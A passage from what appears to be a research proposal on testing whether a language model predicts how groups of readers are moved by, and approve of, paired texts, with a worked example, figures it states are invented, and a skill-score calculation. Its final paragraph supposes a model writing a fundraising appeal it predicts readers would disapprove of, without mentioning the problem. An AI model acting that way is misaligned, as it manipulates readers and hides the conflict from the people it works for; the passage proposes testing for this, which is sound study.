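3. Have independent editors compare the facts and discard any pair in which they differ.
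4. Record the model's predictions for each group before anyone rates the texts.
5. Show each reader one version of each text, without saying who wrote it.

Editing in both directions prevents a model from succeeding just because readers like any polished rewrite. Using new texts reduces the chance that the model has seen reviews of them. The model should write half of the pairs and people the other half, so that it also has to predict responses to prose it didn't write. A pilot study with other readers could find pairs on which the groups disagree. Experienced human editors should make the same predictions, to show how hard the task is.

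Readers should say how much the text moved them and, separately, whether it ought to be used for its stated purpose. Asking both questions distinguishes emotion from approval.

Take the sentence "The town library will close on Friday after 62 years." The town council needs a public notice, and the test uses two versions:

- More moving: "The town library has been open for 62 years. On Friday it will close."
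- Less moving: "The town library, which has been open for 62 years, will close on Friday."

The two versions have the same facts and nearly all the same words, so a list of sad words can't predict any difference in their ratings. The groups are graduates of creative writing programmes and adults who rarely read fiction. The figures in the table are invented. Each is the average rating of the more moving version, on a scale from 1 to 7, minus that of the less moving one.

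| Question and group | Model's prediction | Readers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| How moving? Writing graduates | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| How moving? General readers | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Should the council use it? Writing graduates | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| Should the council use it? General readers | 0.0 | −0.3 |

To check whether the model knows more than popular taste, we can compare it with a rule that predicts the same difference for both groups. To make that rule hard to beat, we give it the true average of the two groups' differences in how moving the versions were, (1.0 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.3. The score is:

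skill = 1 − (model's average squared error / rule's average squared error)

- The model's errors are 0.2 and 0.3, so its average squared error is (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065.
- The rule's errors are 0.7 and 0.7, so its average squared error is 0.49.
- The skill score is 1 − 0.065 / 0.49 = 0.87.

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the rule. Here the model correctly predicted that the short sentences would move the writing graduates more and the general readers slightly less.

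The model did badly on the question about approval. It predicted that the writing graduates would want the council to use the version that moved them, but they preferred the plainer notice. They may have thought that a council shouldn't try to make people sad about its own decision. A test with questions only about emotion would not have revealed this mistake.

One pair could come out right by luck, so the test would need hundreds of pairs. It would also need many readers. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and 100 people from each group read each version, the standard error of the gap between the groups is √(4 × 1.5² / 100) = 0.3. The gap of 1.4 in the example would be more than four times that, so it would be unlikely to be chance. With only ten people from each group reading each version, the standard error would be about 0.95, and the gap could easily be chance.

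A model that passed on both questions would show that it can predict what moves these groups and what they approve of, beyond what word lists and average taste would predict. If it also wrote successful versions itself, it would show that it can use this knowledge when asked. Researchers would still need to check that it wasn't relying on stereotypes, such as "writers like short sentences". They could test it on texts where a group's responses differ from its reputation, and on groups that people rarely write about.

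Passing the test would not show how the model represents these values internally, whether it could apply them to situations unlike any the readers had judged, or what the readers would think after reflection. Researchers could partly address the last limit by letting readers discuss the texts for a week and rate them again, and having the model predict both sets of ratings.

Testing whether the model acts on readers' values would require a request that conflicts with them. Researchers could ask for the charity appeal that will raise the most money, after the model has predicted that readers would disapprove of the most effective version. If it wrote that version without mentioning the problem, it would have shown an understanding of readers' values without acting on them. If it mentioned the problem or wrote an honest appeal instead, that would be encouraging, but the behavior could be a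 habit learned in training that fails in less familiar cases.
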